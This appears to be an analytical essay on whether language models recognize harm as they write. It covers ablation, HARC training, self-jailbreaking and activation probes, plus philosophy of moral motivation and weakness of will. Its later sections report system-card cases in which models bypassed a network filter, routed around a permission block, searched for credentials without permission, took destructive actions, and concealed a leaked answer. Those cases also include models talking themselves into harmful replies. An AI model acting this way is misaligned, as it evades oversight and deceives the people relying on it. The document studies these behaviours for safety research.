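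L is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the harmful reply, so a higher L means a less likely reply. The derivative ∂L/∂W is the rate at which L changes as the weight increases. If a weight is 0.5 and the derivative is −0.2, then I is their product, −0.1, and setting the weight to zero should raise L by about 0.1. The researchers set the weights with the most negative I to zero, except those also important for ordinary tasks.

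The researchers removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 of the 8 billion in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives results for two of the models. All scores except the refusal rates come from tests that bypassed the models' refusals.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen2.5-14B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of replies (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
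| Harmful requests refused | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

When Orgad and colleagues removed a selected set of weights, the models lost nearly all of their ability to write harmful replies but kept most of their ability to refuse, detect harm and explain it. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights, matched for size and location, had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that generating harmful content is separate from understanding it.

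The abilities that survived the change were still damaged. Llama called almost a third of harmless requests harmful afterward, so its perfect score on harmful requests partly reflects a greater tendency to say "yes". The explanation test is also fairly easy in one respect, since a model told to analyze why a request is harmful doesn't have to decide whether it is.

### What a dissociation supports

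Neurologists infer how the brain is organized from what patients can and can't do after an injury. Suppose one patient can read but not write. Writing may depend on something that reading doesn't, or it may just be harder, so that any injury affects it first. If another patient can write but not read, difficulty can't explain both cases. Together, the two cases form a double dissociation, which is much better evidence than either case alone that reading and writing depend on partly different things.

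Orgad and colleagues found a double dissociation between writing harmful replies and refusing. Removing one set of weights impaired harmful writing but not refusal, and removing another set did the reverse. They didn't show a double dissociation between harmful writing and *detection*, which matters more for recognition. In Llama, they couldn't remove detection without also damaging the model's factual knowledge and the coherence of its text. In Qwen, they removed weights tied to detection and preserved most other abilities, but the model then answered "no" to nearly every question about harm. It still explained why requests were harmful almost as well as before, scoring 4.5 out of 5, so the removal may have biased it toward answering "no" without impairing its understanding of harm.

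When the researchers removed refusal from Qwen2.5-14B using an older method that deletes far more weights, the model wrote harmful replies fluently but called only 18% of harmful requests harmful. It also gave wrong explanations, attributing the harm in a request about pirating software to the ambiguity of the phrase "pirate software" and objecting to a request to hack a government database because of spelling. On the inferentialist account, this model had lost much of the concept of harm. It could still write harmful text, so writing such text is not itself evidence that a model recognizes the text as harmful.

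Orgad and colleagues state that the weights they found are necessary for harmful writing but not sufficient. A model that keeps only those weights can't produce language at all. Training the altered models on just 30 harmful examples restored part of their ability to write harmful text, although some replies had the form of a harmful answer with little usable content. This quick recovery suggests that the original change disrupted the writing without erasing the underlying knowledge.

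The weights most important for writing harmful replies barely overlap with those most important for detecting harm. A model's correct verdict on a text is therefore weak evidence that it made the same judgment while writing, since the two tasks may rely on different parts of the model. But those parts can still share information. The part that detects harm might produce a signal that the part that writes could use. Removing weights from one part doesn't show whether such a signal exists or whether it affects the writing.

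### Training a model to act on the signal

Chua and colleagues tried to make models respond to the signal. Their method, HARC, adds a small set of trainable weights, equal to about 1% of the model, and penalizes the model when its readings on a harmful request are too low:

L = max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(refusal))

Each p is the cosine between the model's activations and the harm or refusal direction, and m is a target of 0.5. If the harm reading is 0.4 and the refusal reading is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Training adjusts the new weights to reduce this penalty. A similar penalty applies to the first 32 tokens of the reply, and another keeps both readings low for harmless requests. Training also teaches the model to write refusals to harmful requests, while another term keeps its replies to harmless ones close to the original model's.

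Average attack success on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 43% to 9% across four kinds of disguised request. These percentages are rescaled averages of a judge model's 1-to-5 ratings, not shares of attacks that succeeded, so the fall corresponds to a drop from about 2.7 to 1.4 on the judge's scale. Success fell from 66% to 1% for requests that used persuasion, but only from 35% to 29% for requests presented as code, where the harm signal had been weak both before and during the reply.

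Chua and colleagues explain the difference by saying that HARC "amplifies and binds an existing recognition signal" and can do little where there is no signal to amplify. This fits their view that the model already recognized the harm and only needed to act on it. But plain refusal training on the same data, which doesn't use the harm signal, also did worst on the code requests, where it raised attack success from 35% to 46%. Code may look unlike the training examples used in both methods, so the failure isn't specific evidence about recognition.

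Comparing versions of the training shows how much the signal contributed. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three of the four kinds of disguise. The last column shows how often the model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Training | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 11% |
| Refusals only | 18% | 24% |
| Refusals, staying close to the original on harmless requests | 23% | 7% |
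| The same, with penalties on readings of the request | 12% | 4% |
| The same, with penalties on readings of the reply | 11% | 8% |
| Full HARC | 12% | 4% |

More than half of the improvement came without the directions. Adding the penalties roughly halved the remaining attack success, but penalties on the request worked about as well as penalties on the reply, and combining them brought no further reduction. The result therefore gives no particular support to the idea that models had been recognizing harm *during* the reply and that HARC used this recognition.

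The penalty also pushes each reading up separately whenever the people who prepared the data labeled the request harmful, so it connects the two signals less than the name "coupling" suggests. In the example above, the refusal reading of 0.1 adds 0.4 to the penalty whatever the harm reading is. Training may still lead the model to base refusal on its harm signal, since that would be efficient, but the model could also learn to raise both readings in response to some other feature of harmful requests.

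The signal also changes during training. Every 200 steps, Chua and colleagues calculate new directions from the partly trained model and blend them with the old ones. A strong harm reading at the end may therefore partly result from the training.

HARC is better evidence that training created a new link than that the original model already recognized harm. If a company connects a smoke sensor to its sprinklers and they work, the sensor must have been responding to smoke, but it wasn't triggering the sprinklers before. The success of the training suggests that the original model carried information that correlated with harm, which probes had already shown. Changing the model's weights can't show whether the original model *used* that information.

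Someone who thinks the model recognized harm before this training could reply that it learned the link quickly, in 4,000 training steps, because the judgment was already there. To test this, researchers could repeat the training with the same labels but replace the harm direction with a random one or one for a neutral topic. If HARC worked equally well, the labels would account for its success. If it worked much worse, the original direction must have carried something useful, though that might still be a reaction to alarming topics. Chua and colleagues compared versions that leave out parts of the training, but none that swap the direction.

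### The experiment still missing

None of these interventions both alters a harm signal while a model writes an ordinary harmful reply and measures effects other than refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) comes closest. After an attack had made a model comply, the study added a harm direction that, used as a probe, had perfectly separated harmful from harmless cases. Adding it throughout the prompt and reply restored refusal for up to 83% of harmful requests, but also made the model refuse 40% of harmless ones. Adding it only during the reply restored refusal for 74% of harmful requests and made the model refuse 28% of harmless ones. At higher strengths, adding it during the reply made the text incoherent.

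The paper treats the extra refusals as a sign that the direction is a poor tool for controlling the model. That is reasonable for a developer, but the refusals are less informative about recognition. If the direction represented the judgment "this is harmful", adding it while the model processes a harmless case should make the model treat that case as harmful and refuse. A direction that only triggered refusal would produce the same result, so counting refusals can't distinguish the two.

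A better experiment could use the painkiller schedule. The model would write it in answer to an innocent question, without any attack, and then write the shopping list and the note to the user's sister. Once the reply contained both the dose and the interval, researchers would set only the suspected danger signal to its value at the same point in a safe schedule. They would also give the safe schedule the signal from the dangerous one. Using values from real replies would keep the signal within its natural range. For comparison, they would make equally large changes along the refusal direction and random directions.

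They would then score all the inferences in the battery and the rest of the reply. By the standard set earlier for this task, a signal that carried a judgment of harm should change the advice throughout the reply, not just trigger a refusal or a stock warning. The model should still add up the doses correctly.

Lowering the signal is more important than raising it, because it tests whether the model was already using the signal. But the test is informative only if the danger already affects the reply, for instance through a warning or a smaller dose for the sister. If the model writes the dangerous schedule, the list and the note with no sign of the danger, there is no effect to remove. Raising the signal might then produce a warning, but this would show only that the model could respond to a stronger signal, not that it had responded to the original one.

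## Writing what one can classify as harmful

Suppose a model writes the dangerous painkiller schedule and, when the user asks, says it is harmful. Researchers have begun to measure such gaps between what a model judges and what it does. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a model first judges, as an observer, which option in a scenario is right. It then faces a matching scenario as the agent, and the researchers log what it does. If its action doesn't match its judgment, they interpret this as the model contradicting itself. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the gap widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents.

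But a model can produce two conflicting outputs without any conflict within it. Philosophers use the word akrasia for acting or believing against one's own judgment. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) argues that conflicting outputs alone don't justify attributing akrasia, because the model may simply have received two different prompts. At least four explanations fit the painkiller case.

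| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model missed the harm | It added up the doses only when the user asked | There is no danger signal during the writing, and the note to the user's sister repeats the dangerous doses |
| Its judgment had no hold on the act | It registered the danger and wrote the schedule anyway | The signal stays high and changes other parts of the reply, such as the sister's doses, but not the schedule |
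| Its judgment changed | It registered the danger, found an excuse, and then took the schedule to be acceptable | The signal falls after the excuse and before the dangerous doses, and removing the excuse prevents the fall |
| It doesn't count harm against the act | It calls the schedule "harmful" by people's standard but has no tendency to avoid harm | It shows no preference for safe options, even when they cost nothing |

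More than one of these can be true of the same reply. It is especially hard to tell a model whose judgment doesn't control what it writes from one that doesn't treat harm as a reason to stop, since both detect the danger and continue. Researchers could offer the model two schedules that are equally good at relieving the pain and pleasing the user, but only one of which is safe. A model with even a weak aversion to harm should usually choose the safe one, while a model that can only identify what people call harmful should show no preference.

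### Models that talk themselves into complying

Researchers can read the chain of thought that led a reasoning model to a harmful reply. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including three sizes of s1.1, two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and a Nemotron model from Nvidia. Developers had made these by taking models that refused harmful requests and training them further on harmless material such as mathematics, science problems and code. For the s1.1 models, they used only 1,000 such examples.

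Yong and Bach gave the models 313 undisguised harmful requests. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, but the reasoning models did so between 60% and 95% of the time. These figures include some fairly weak answers, because a reply counted as harmful if it contained even one useful detail or some vague guidance.

In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, the reasoning contained at least one sentence that explained away the harm. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. For example, when they asked s1.1-7B to plan the theft of customers' credit card details from a shop, it wrote in its reasoning that this is a serious crime. It then wrote that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses, though nothing in the request suggested this, and produced the plan. Other excuses were that the question was hypothetical, that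 answering might do some good, or that the act might be legal in another country.

In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the models also correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal in their working. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models to classify the requests, they answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. But all the requests were harmful, as in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, so a model could have scored well by always answering "unsafe". The statements in the working are better evidence that the models could tell the requests were harmful.

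To see what changed inside s1.1-7B, Yong and Bach built two directions from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it was trained from. For the "perceived harmfulness" direction, they instructed Qwen to treat requests as harmful and answer "unsafe", or to treat them as benign and answer "safe", and compared the average activations. They built the "compliance" direction in the same way, with instructions to help or to refuse. They measured how far each sentence of s1.1-7B's reasoning moved its activations along the two directions.

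They also ran a control on 102 cases they had checked by hand. When the model wrote an excuse, they kept everything before it and had the model write a new sentence from that point until it wrote one without an excuse.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| The replacement | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Yong and Bach also steered the model after it had written an excuse. Without steering, about 90% of its answers accurately outlined how to carry out the request. Adding the perceived harmfulness direction made it refuse more often, especially when the steering was stronger. In one published example, the model had suggested that someone asking how to build a website promoting white supremacy might just be curious. After steering, it reasoned that the user might be planning something illegal and dangerous, and it refused on legal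 and ethical grounds. This is better evidence than a refusal alone, because the model's stated reasons changed too.

### Which explanation the results favor

Of the four explanations, these results best fit the one in which the model's judgment changed. The models wrote that the request was harmful, the internal reading fell when they wrote an excuse, and raising the reading again brought back refusals. A model that had missed the harm would not have described it in its reasoning. If the judgment had stayed the same but had not affected what the model did, the excuse should not have lowered the reading.

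But the judgment also seems to have had less influence on s1.1-7B from the start. At the end of the request, before the model had written any working, its compliance reading was already strongly positive, while the original model's was strongly negative. Yong and Bach also trained a version of s1.1-7B with 50 added examples of reasoning about safety, and it refused more than 95% of harmful requests. About 37% of its safe replies still contained excuses in the working, so making an excuse doesn't always lead a model to comply. Yong and Bach therefore attribute self-jailbreaking to a combination of greater compliance and lower perceived harm. They also suggest that the model plays down the harm in order to comply, but their results don't show that it does so for that purpose.

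Yong and Bach built the harm direction by telling a model which answer to give, so it may partly measure a readiness to answer "unsafe" rather than perceived harm. The starting level also depended on how the direction was built. Before the model began reasoning, harmful requests registered as safe on a direction built from its responses and as unsafe on one built from the prompts. In the example that Yong and Bach analyzed closely, the level fell on both directions when the model made excuses. The activations are therefore better evidence that perceived harm fell than that it was high to begin with. The claim that it was high rests mainly on what the models wrote.

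Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, found more mixed results using 2,000 requests from a collection that includes disguised ones. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analyzed, the model identified the risk in its reasoning and then overrode that assessment. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 93.7%. Across five models, 37% to 41% of the overrides involved reinterpreting the user's intention as benign, as in self-jailbreaking. Another 57% to 59% involved answering with a warning attached, and the rest involved faulty logic.

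Mao and colleagues define this category, a warning followed by a harmful answer, as cases in which the model assumes that a warning is enough to reduce the harm. If so, the model would have changed its judgment about the reply as a whole, though it can look as if it judged the answer harmful and wrote it anyway. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by asking the model, at that point in its reasoning, whether the answer would still be harmful with the warning attached.

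Both studies concern harmful requests. The painkiller question is innocent, so the user has no bad intention for a model to explain away. The model could still rationalize the reply, for instance by assuming that the user will check the label, but neither study tested this.

### Whether a sincere judgment must motivate

If a model's judgment that a reply is harmful stays the same and it writes the reply anyway, some philosophers would doubt that it made the judgment at all. Their doubt rests on motivational internalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) defines as the view that a person can't sincerely make a moral judgment without at least some motivation to act on it. Other desires can outweigh that motivation, and most internalists allow that depression or weakness of will can defeat it. Externalists hold that moral judgments motivate people only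 because people also have suitable desires, such as a desire to be moral.

Michael Smith defends internalism with the example of Jones, who protests outside an abortion clinic. If a friend convinces her that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop protesting. An internalist can explain this change through the nature of moral judgment. Smith argues that an externalist must instead explain it by a general desire in good people to do whatever is right, whereas good people care directly about things like justice and the welfare of those they love. Externalists reply that a person can have both kinds of concern. David Brink adds that moral motivation could be widespread and predictable without being necessary, for example if sympathy is a deep feature of human psychology.

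The dispute often centers on the amoralist, who seems to judge that an act is wrong but doesn't care at all. Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists cite psychopaths and people with depression as everyday examples. Internalists answer that a true amoralist is impossible and that anyone who seems to be one either lacks the concept of wrongness or isn't sincere. R. M. Hare suggested that some people use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what others call wrong. An unrepentant criminal who hopes for a shorter sentence might tell the judge that what he did was "wrong" in this sense.

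Evidence from brain injuries hasn't settled whether someone can make a moral judgment without being motivated by it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adina Roskies points to patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain. These patients reason about morality at a normal level but often fail to act accordingly, and they lack the usual skin response to emotionally charged material. Roskies concludes that they make moral judgments without being motivated. Critics reply that the patients may be motivated, or may use moral words only to report what other people consider right or wrong. The same dispute would arise over a model that describes harm well but never avoids it.

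Some internalists accept a looser connection between moral judgment and motivation. Suppose someone has helped the sick and poor for 20 years and still thinks she ought to, but no longer feels moved to do it. On one version, her present judgment counts as moral because related judgments motivated her in the past. On a communal version, a belief counts as moral if beliefs with that content motivate people in the believer's community. A model learned its moral vocabulary from people who care about harm. If they count as its community, the model might make moral judgments on the communal version even if those judgments don't motivate it.

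Externalism fits with the idea, stated in the subtitle of *Principled Under Pressure*, that post-training decides whether models act on their moral judgments. If moral judgment and motivation are separate, training may or may not connect them. An internalist could accept the same experimental results but hold that the model has no moral judgment of its own until training gives it some tendency to act accordingly.

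### Weakness of will

Weakness of will, in the traditional sense, is acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgment of what would be best overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains that Hare thought this impossible. On his view, if someone can do what they think they ought to do and doesn't, they never fully held that judgment. J. L. Austin's counterexample is a diner who takes two portions of an ice cream dessert when there is one for each person. The diner does this without losing control or snatching at the food, and Austin observes that people often "succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse".

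Donald Davidson tried to explain how such a person could still be making a judgment. He separated the thought that all the considerations favor an option from the conclusion that the option is better. In the encyclopedia's illustration, Hercule Poirot sees that the evidence points to Colonel Mustard but hasn't yet concluded that Mustard is guilty. Similarly, a weak-willed person sees that the reasons favor stopping but doesn't conclude that stopping is better. Michael Bratman objects with the case of Sam, who does conclude that it would be best to stop drinking and still drinks.

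A model's written reasoning might list the dangers of a reply without concluding that it should refuse, or it might state that conclusion and write the reply anyway. If models rarely comply after stating the conclusion, their failures resemble the ones Davidson describes. If stating it makes little difference to whether they comply, the models are more like Sam.

Neither description fits self-jailbreaking very well, because the excuse lowers the model's assessment of the harm before the model acts. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* makes a similar point about models that abandon an answer when a user objects. These models give up the belief, so they don't hold it against their own judgment of the evidence. Richard Holton's account is closer. He defines weakness of will as unreasonably abandoning a resolution because of the sort of temptation it was meant to resist. A model's training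 to refuse is loosely like a resolution, since developers intend it to withstand the model's tendency to please the user.

Alison McIntyre uses Holton's account to argue that people who give in but still think they should have resisted are typically more rational than people who persuade themselves that giving in was fine, because staying clear-headed about one's reasons is a modest accomplishment. By that standard, a model that writes the painkiller schedule and still judges it dangerous does better than one that explains the danger away.

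### Whether "harmful" is a moral word

These arguments concern judgments that an act is wrong, or that another act would be better overall. A judgment about an act's effects may not move a person to act. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person can believe that an antibiotic would cure an infection without being moved to take it, since that also depends on what the person wants. According to the encyclopedia's discussion of weakness of will, there is nothing puzzling about someone who chooses one dessert while judging another to be healthier. It would be puzzling if they also judged the healthier one to be better all things considered.

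"This schedule could destroy the user's liver" is a judgment about effects. A poisoner can sincerely believe it, and has to believe it to choose the dose. In this sense of "harmful", internalism gives us no reason to doubt that an unmoved model recognizes the harm. The model can be right about the liver whether or not it cares, so it need not be using "harmful" in inverted commas, to mean only what other people call harmful.

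The word "harmful" is partly evaluative, since calling something harmful implies that it is bad for someone. But a harmful act can still be the right thing to do, as when a surgeon cuts into a patient. One could argue that anyone who understands what harm is must count it as some reason against an act, even if other reasons outweigh it. Under this weak form of internalism about harm, no model could fully understand harm and give it no weight. The poisoner is a difficult case for this view, because the poisoner seems to treat the harm to the victim as a reason *for* the act.

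When researchers ask a model whether text is "harmful", the word can also mean that a good assistant should not produce the text. Yong and Bach combined these meanings in their classification question, which explained "unsafe" as violating ethical guidelines or potentially causing harm. An answer of "unsafe" might mean that the text is dangerous, that it breaks a rule, or that the model shouldn't help. Internalism applies most directly to the last of these, which is the judgment in the stopping reading of the original claim. Researchers could avoid the ambiguity by asking separately what would happen to the user, whether a policy forbids the reply, and whether the model should write it.

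### Knowing that and knowing how

One can also doubt that a model knows something it can state but fails to use. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, describes a chess player who can recite every rule and piece of tactical advice that a better player can offer, but still plays badly. The player knows *that* certain moves are good but doesn't know *how* to play well. More advice won't help, because applying it takes skill too. Applying a rule can't always require considering another rule first, because then nobody could begin.

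Ryle treats the person who knows moral rules and breaks them as a special case of the well-informed fool. He describes filling and lighting his own pipe while agreeing with himself that he should smoke less: "I listen and am convinced, but I do not obey". He also distinguishes "museum-possession" of knowledge from "workshop-possession". If someone can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but can't use it to work out another distance, we would say that they no longer really know it.

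A model that condemns the painkiller schedule only when asked seems to have museum-possession of the danger, meaning that it has the knowledge but doesn't know how to use it. This description fits the models that kept approving prohibited doses after Kousar and colleagues gave them the rules. It is a worse fit for the models Ding and colleagues tested, which could apply what they knew once told to check for harm.

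Jason Stanley rejects Ryle's distinction and holds that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, as Kremer (2017) describes in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*. If Stanley is right, the model may lack a piece of knowledge about how to write a safe schedule rather than a separate kind of ability. Ryle's contrast between drill and training may matter more to developers. Drill produces blind habits, whereas training teaches people to judge and correct their own performance. A model drilled to refuse alarming requests would still write the calmly worded painkiller schedule, but a model trained in Ryle's sense would check the total.

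### What the three accounts say

The behavioural, representational and inferentialist accounts give different verdicts on whether the model recognized the harm while writing, depending on which explanation is true.

| What happened | Behavioural account | Representational account | Inferentialist account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model missed the harm | Partly, since it would have answered correctly if asked | No | No, although it has the concept |
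| Its judgment had no hold on the act | In between, since only some of its conduct fits | Yes, if the state affected something else, such as the sister's doses | Yes, if it drew other conclusions from the danger |
| Its judgment changed | Yes at first, then less so as its dispositions shifted | Yes before the excuse, but less clearly afterwards | Yes at first, but it withdrew the judgment without a good reason |
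| It doesn't count harm against the act | Yes, if its other conduct fits and its aims explain the rest | Yes | Yes for the effects, but not for the conclusion that it should stop |

Unlike the other two accounts, the inferentialist account directly raises the question of whether the excuse in a case of self-jailbreaking justified the change of mind. A letter from the shop authorizing the user could be a reason to reconsider the request for card details, but the mere possibility that the user works in security is not, because the same could be said of almost any thief. A model that drops its judgment so easily has a weaker grasp of what would cancel that judgment.

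Some of the disagreement in the table is verbal. Suppose a danger signal stays high throughout the reply and causes the model to lower the sister's doses but not to change the schedule. Defenders of the behavioural account would call this in-between recognition, and defenders of the representational account would call it recognition that failed to control part of the reply. If they agree about what the model would do after every change to the prompt, the activations or the training, they differ only over the word "recognizes". Similarly, if an internalist and an externalist agree about everything an unmoved model would do, they differ only over the words when they disagree about whether it "really" judges its reply to be wrong.

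Other disagreements are about facts. An experiment would come out differently depending on whether the model had added up the doses by the time it wrote them, whether an excuse had first lowered its assessment of the harm, and whether it ever prefers a safe option for its own sake. Timing matters in Yong and Bach's account, which describes the models as "aware" of the harm and also as perceiving less of it after an excuse. Both descriptions can be true if "aware" refers to what the model wrote earlier, or would answer if asked, and the lower perception refers to its state when it begins the harmful reply.

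## How much recognition alignment arguments need

Researchers who say that a model recognized the danger in its painkiller schedule usually want to draw a further conclusion. They may infer that a monitor could have caught the reply, that a little training would prevent it, that the model has bad motives, that it lied if it called the schedule safe, or that people can ask it about its own safety and hold it to account. These conclusions require different amounts of recognition. In the arguments below, the premise about recognition is in italics.

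### Monitoring

1. *The model's activations differ between harmful and harmless replies.*
2. A program can read the difference in time to stop the reply.
3. The program can still do so when topics and disguises change, and when the model fails to refuse.
4. So the program can catch harmful replies that get past the model's own refusals.

The first premise requires only that some state of the model correlate with harm. The model needn't believe anything or use that state. The state could be like the thermometer's casing, which expands in the heat but controls nothing.

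In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5, a probe for "feeling bored" flagged a transcript in which the model found the finished solution to a coding task in the project's history and used it without telling the user (*System Card*, June 2026). The alarm was useful whether or not the model was bored, but one useful alarm is little evidence that the probe is accurate. Readers can't tell from the published cases how many alarms were false, because Anthropic had Claude filter the flagged transcripts and people review the most concerning ones.

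The third premise is more demanding, because a monitor is most useful where the model itself fails:

P(harm gets through) = P(model misses it) × P(monitor misses it, given that the model did)

Suppose a model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests and a monitor, used alone, also misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of harmful requests get past both. If the monitor only detects whether the model is about to refuse, it may miss the same requests the model does, and 10% get through. The probes that Mishra and colleagues tested rarely caught much more than the models' own refusals did.

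Training can also make a monitor unreliable. If developers reward a model for producing the monitor reading they want, as HARC does, the model may learn to produce that reading without getting better at judging harm. Anthropic states that it never used probe scores as a direct training signal, though it sometimes fixed training problems that the probes had revealed. Such fixes are less likely to make the probes unreliable than training on their scores, but they still tend to remove the problems the probes can detect and leave those they miss.

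### Repair

1. The model sometimes writes harmful replies.
2. *When it does, something in its activations already marks the harm.*
3. Training can make that signal stop or correct the reply without changing much else.
4. So training doesn't have to teach the model which replies are harmful.

This argument works only if the signal is present in the cases where the model fails. A strong average signal across harmful replies isn't enough, because the signal may be missing in those cases. If a model never adds up the doses, there is no signal to connect, and training on the painkiller schedule might only make the model wary of painkillers.

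Anthropic's April card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment that bears on the third premise. A user had asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the result with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials. It searched for them in places it had no permission to look, including the memory of a running program. The experiment used features, which are directions that a separate program finds in a model's activations and that researchers label by looking at the texts where each is most active. A feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active at points during the search and peaked as the model turned to its most aggressive methods.

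When the researchers strongly amplified this feature, the model often called the task unsafe and declined to continue, as someone hoping to repair the model would want. But suppressing the feature also reduced the search, because the model didn't consider looking in those places and tried to complete the task in ordinary ways. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad behavior *more* common, while stronger amplification mostly produced refusals.

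Anthropic's explanation is that such features represent both the content of the forbidden action and something negative about it. A weak signal may prime the model for the action, while a strong one may trigger refusal. If so, a developer who strengthened the signal slightly could make the model behave worse. The repair argument therefore requires evidence that the signal exists and evidence of how the model responds to it at different strengths. It doesn't require that the model already used the signal as a judgment of harm.

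### Diagnosis

1. The model did something harmful or forbidden.
2. *It recognized this while it was acting.*
3. An agent that recognizes a harm and goes ahead must care more about something else.
4. So the fault lies in the model's motives, not in its knowledge.

The second premise requires the model to make a judgment about harm as it acts, not just to be able to recognize harm. The judgment must be about the action and not just its topic, and it must be able to influence what the model does next. A correct verdict obtained afterwards does not show that any of these conditions was met.

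The conclusion also needs separate evidence about motives. Chalmers points out that believing a dangerous outcome has occurred is very different from having that outcome as a goal. Friedman and Duede note that, compared with the work on belief, researchers have made few attempts to identify desires in models by looking for internal states with the right features.

The third premise is doubtful too. A model may reason its way out of a judgment, as in self-jailbreaking, or the judgment may not affect what it writes. Anthropic's experiments suggest that a model may also act without deliberating. The researchers took real coding sessions that had ended in a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, cut them off just before that action, and had an early version of Mythos Preview continue them many times. Steering the model towards calm and relaxation made it deliberate less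 and act destructively more often. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect.

A developer who blamed the behavior in these sessions only on bad motives might try to change the model's goals, even though rewarding it for pausing before irreversible steps would work better. Habit could also explain the behavior. Anthropic traced some of the unwanted behavior to training data that had specifically reinforced closely related actions, but had difficulty attributing the changes to more general internal mechanisms.

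### What Anthropic means by "aware"

Anthropic's system cards prominently make the kind of claim that the diagnosis argument needs. In the summary of the June card, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and that "it is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". The more detailed findings limit this to "some cases". In the methods section, Anthropic warns that its main tool can hallucinate, and that the tool's output alone shows only that the model associates its situation with certain concepts, not that it is reasoning about them or acting on them.

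The tool is a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short text descriptions. Anthropic applied it to transcripts that probes or other methods had already flagged, and told the Claude-based investigator using it to look for conflicts between the model's internal representations and its stated reasoning. This is a sensible way to find examples, but it can't establish how often a model is aware of breaking a rule, or how often the tool would produce similar descriptions of innocent behavior.

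In one example, the developer's instructions forbade direct internet access, and the system blocked the model's first attempt. The model then wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, but it disguised its next attempt so that it would get past the filter. The tool described this as a deliberate bypass. A programmer reading the command would probably have said the same, so the tool may have revealed little that the text didn't already show.

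The model's conduct is better evidence, because there is little reason to disguise a request unless one expects the filter to block it. It is fair to say that the model knowingly got around the filter, but this doesn't show that it thought doing so was wrong. Researchers could give the model the same task with permission to get around the filter. If the tool still described a bypass in the same terms, it would be detecting the technique, not the model's judgment that it was breaking a rule.

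The April card's general claim is also stronger than its findings in individual cases. Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview "often recognizes transgressive actions as such while taking them". But when Anthropic analyzed the search for credentials, it found no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong, only that the model was aware they might be unsafe or cross a boundary.

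In a second session, a safety filter blocked the model from giving a script dangerous permissions. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned a way for the user to supply the same permissions later. Features for policy violation and secrecy were active, but according to another tool, which puts activations into words, the model regarded its plan as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that these features reflect the model's attempt to get around the filter, but don't indicate that it considered the attempt wrong.

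That conclusion is more accurate than the headline. "Transgressive" can mean that an action breaks a rule or that the agent shouldn't do it, and a model could represent that an action breaks a rule without judging that the agent shouldn't do it. In the terms used for harmful replies, these sessions offer some support for something like the text reading, in which the model represents the kind of action involved, and much less for the stopping reading.

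Feature labels can mislead in the same way. In a training task that involved deleting files, a bug had left the model without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as the model considered doing this. Anthropic says the model represented ignoring an implied restriction as morally wrong. But the task called for removing the files, and emptying them was a valid solution. The model may have made a strange moral judgment, or the feature may respond to workarounds in general as well as to guilt.

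Anthropic has better support for a different claim in the June card, that the model is sometimes aware of being graded during training. The researchers sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript instead of choosing suspicious passages, compared different kinds of training task, and checked the results with separately built probes. When they steered the model away from representations of being graded, it became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its good conduct or announce that it was following instructions. They used a different version of Mythos 5, so the results may not carry over exactly. But they did test whether these representations affect the model's behavior, and the June card's examples of awareness of wrongdoing include no such test.

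### Dishonesty

1. The model says that its output is safe.
2. *When it says so, it believes that the output isn't safe.*
3. It presents the statement as its own view and not as part of a role.
4. So the model is being dishonest.

A signal that correlates with harm isn't enough for this argument, because a probe and a model's answer can disagree for reasons other than lying. The second premise needs a state that functions as a belief about this output when the model makes the statement. But Friedman and Duede note that a system's beliefs might be fragmented, with different contexts bringing out different ones. A model that calls the painkiller schedule safe in one conversation and dangerous in another could then be sincere both times.

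The most convincing example in the April card involves an early version of Mythos Preview. The model had instructions not to read the database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran an overly broad search, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked figure without disclosing its source. It also widened the margin of error, reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

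Anthropic found no concerning features active during the search itself, which suggests that the model saw the answer by accident. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active once the answer appeared. The model's written reasoning and the altered margin make sense together only if the model believed it had the answer and was trying to hide this. The activations support that explanation, but a careful reader could have reached it from the reasoning and the submitted answer. Anthropic found no clear cover-ups of this kind in the final version.

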